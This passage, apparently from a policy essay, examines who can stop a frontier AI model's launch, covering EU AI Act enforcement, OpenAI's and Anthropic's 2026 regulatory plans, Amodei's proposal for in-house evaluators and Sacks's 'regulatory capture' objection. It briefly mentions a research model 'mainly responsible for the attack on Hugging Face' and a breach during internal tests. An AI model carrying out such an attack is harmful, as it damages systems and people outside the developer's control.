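Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, which is large enough to affect its decision about when to launch.

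The Act doesn't require a company to get the Commission's approval before a launch, so the Commission would usually intervene after people had started using the model. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market, so it probably wouldn't apply to a research model that the company never meant to release, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

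In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for national rules, eight days apart. The plans differed most on the consequences of an evaluation. Under OpenAI's, the outside evaluator can't block a launch, while under Anthropic's, the government can block or reverse one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute compared Anthropic's plan to the way the US Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. It also noted that most of what OpenAI's plan would need to work, such as definitions of danger thresholds and organisations to do the assessing, doesn't exist yet.

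Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each offence. This would avoid the weakness of SB 53's flat limit. State laws would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict.

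In November Amodei extended the idea from launches to training. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

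Covering training is an improvement, since the July breach happened during internal tests. Evaluators inside the building would also have better access than METR usually gets, and could notice a problem before anyone had reported it. But evaluators who share an office for years with the staff they inspect may come to see things their way. Much would depend on who employs them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June framework, has governments and industry jointly set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding, which gives the companies some influence over their inspectors.

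David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable. A company worth hundreds of billions can afford evaluators and delays that might ruin a small competitor, and it would have more say than a newcomer in what counts as a safe model. But the waiting period would mainly restrain companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, as California did.

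The history of the Accord suggests that Sacks's worry applies more to the design of an inspectorate than to the idea of having one. If the critics of the RMG Sustainability Council are right, the trouble began when factory owners got seats on the board of the body that inspects them. Before that, the programme had operated for years without owners on its board, and nobody could interfere with the chief inspector's schedule or reports. A government could fund inspections through a levy on AI companies without giving them a say in choosing the inspector.

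### Who can stop a launch

As of early December 2026, AI companies' own executives and boards still have the surest power to stop a launch. Among outsiders, the European Commission has the clearest legal authority, though only over the European market. There seems to be no public case of it ordering an AI company to withdraw a model.

American courts can order a company to stop an activity, and four advocacy groups have asked for such orders against five AI developers. The process is slow, and judges usually want evidence of a specific harm, which is hard to provide when nobody outside the company has examined the model.

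The American government has no general licensing system for AI models, but it can pressure companies, as it reportedly did over models like Mythos. Few companies would want to defy a government that is also a large customer. Informal pressure can work faster than a law, but it leaves outsiders with little to check, and the next official may not want to use it.

METR and the two government institutes can't stop a launch, and under SB 53 California's attorney general can only seek fines. The Accord's engineers had no power to close a building either, but more than 200 brands had promised to stop buying from any owner who ignored them. Even without a new law, banks, hospitals and other large customers could similarly promise not to buy an AI model until an independent tester had examined it and the company had fixed any problems the tester found.
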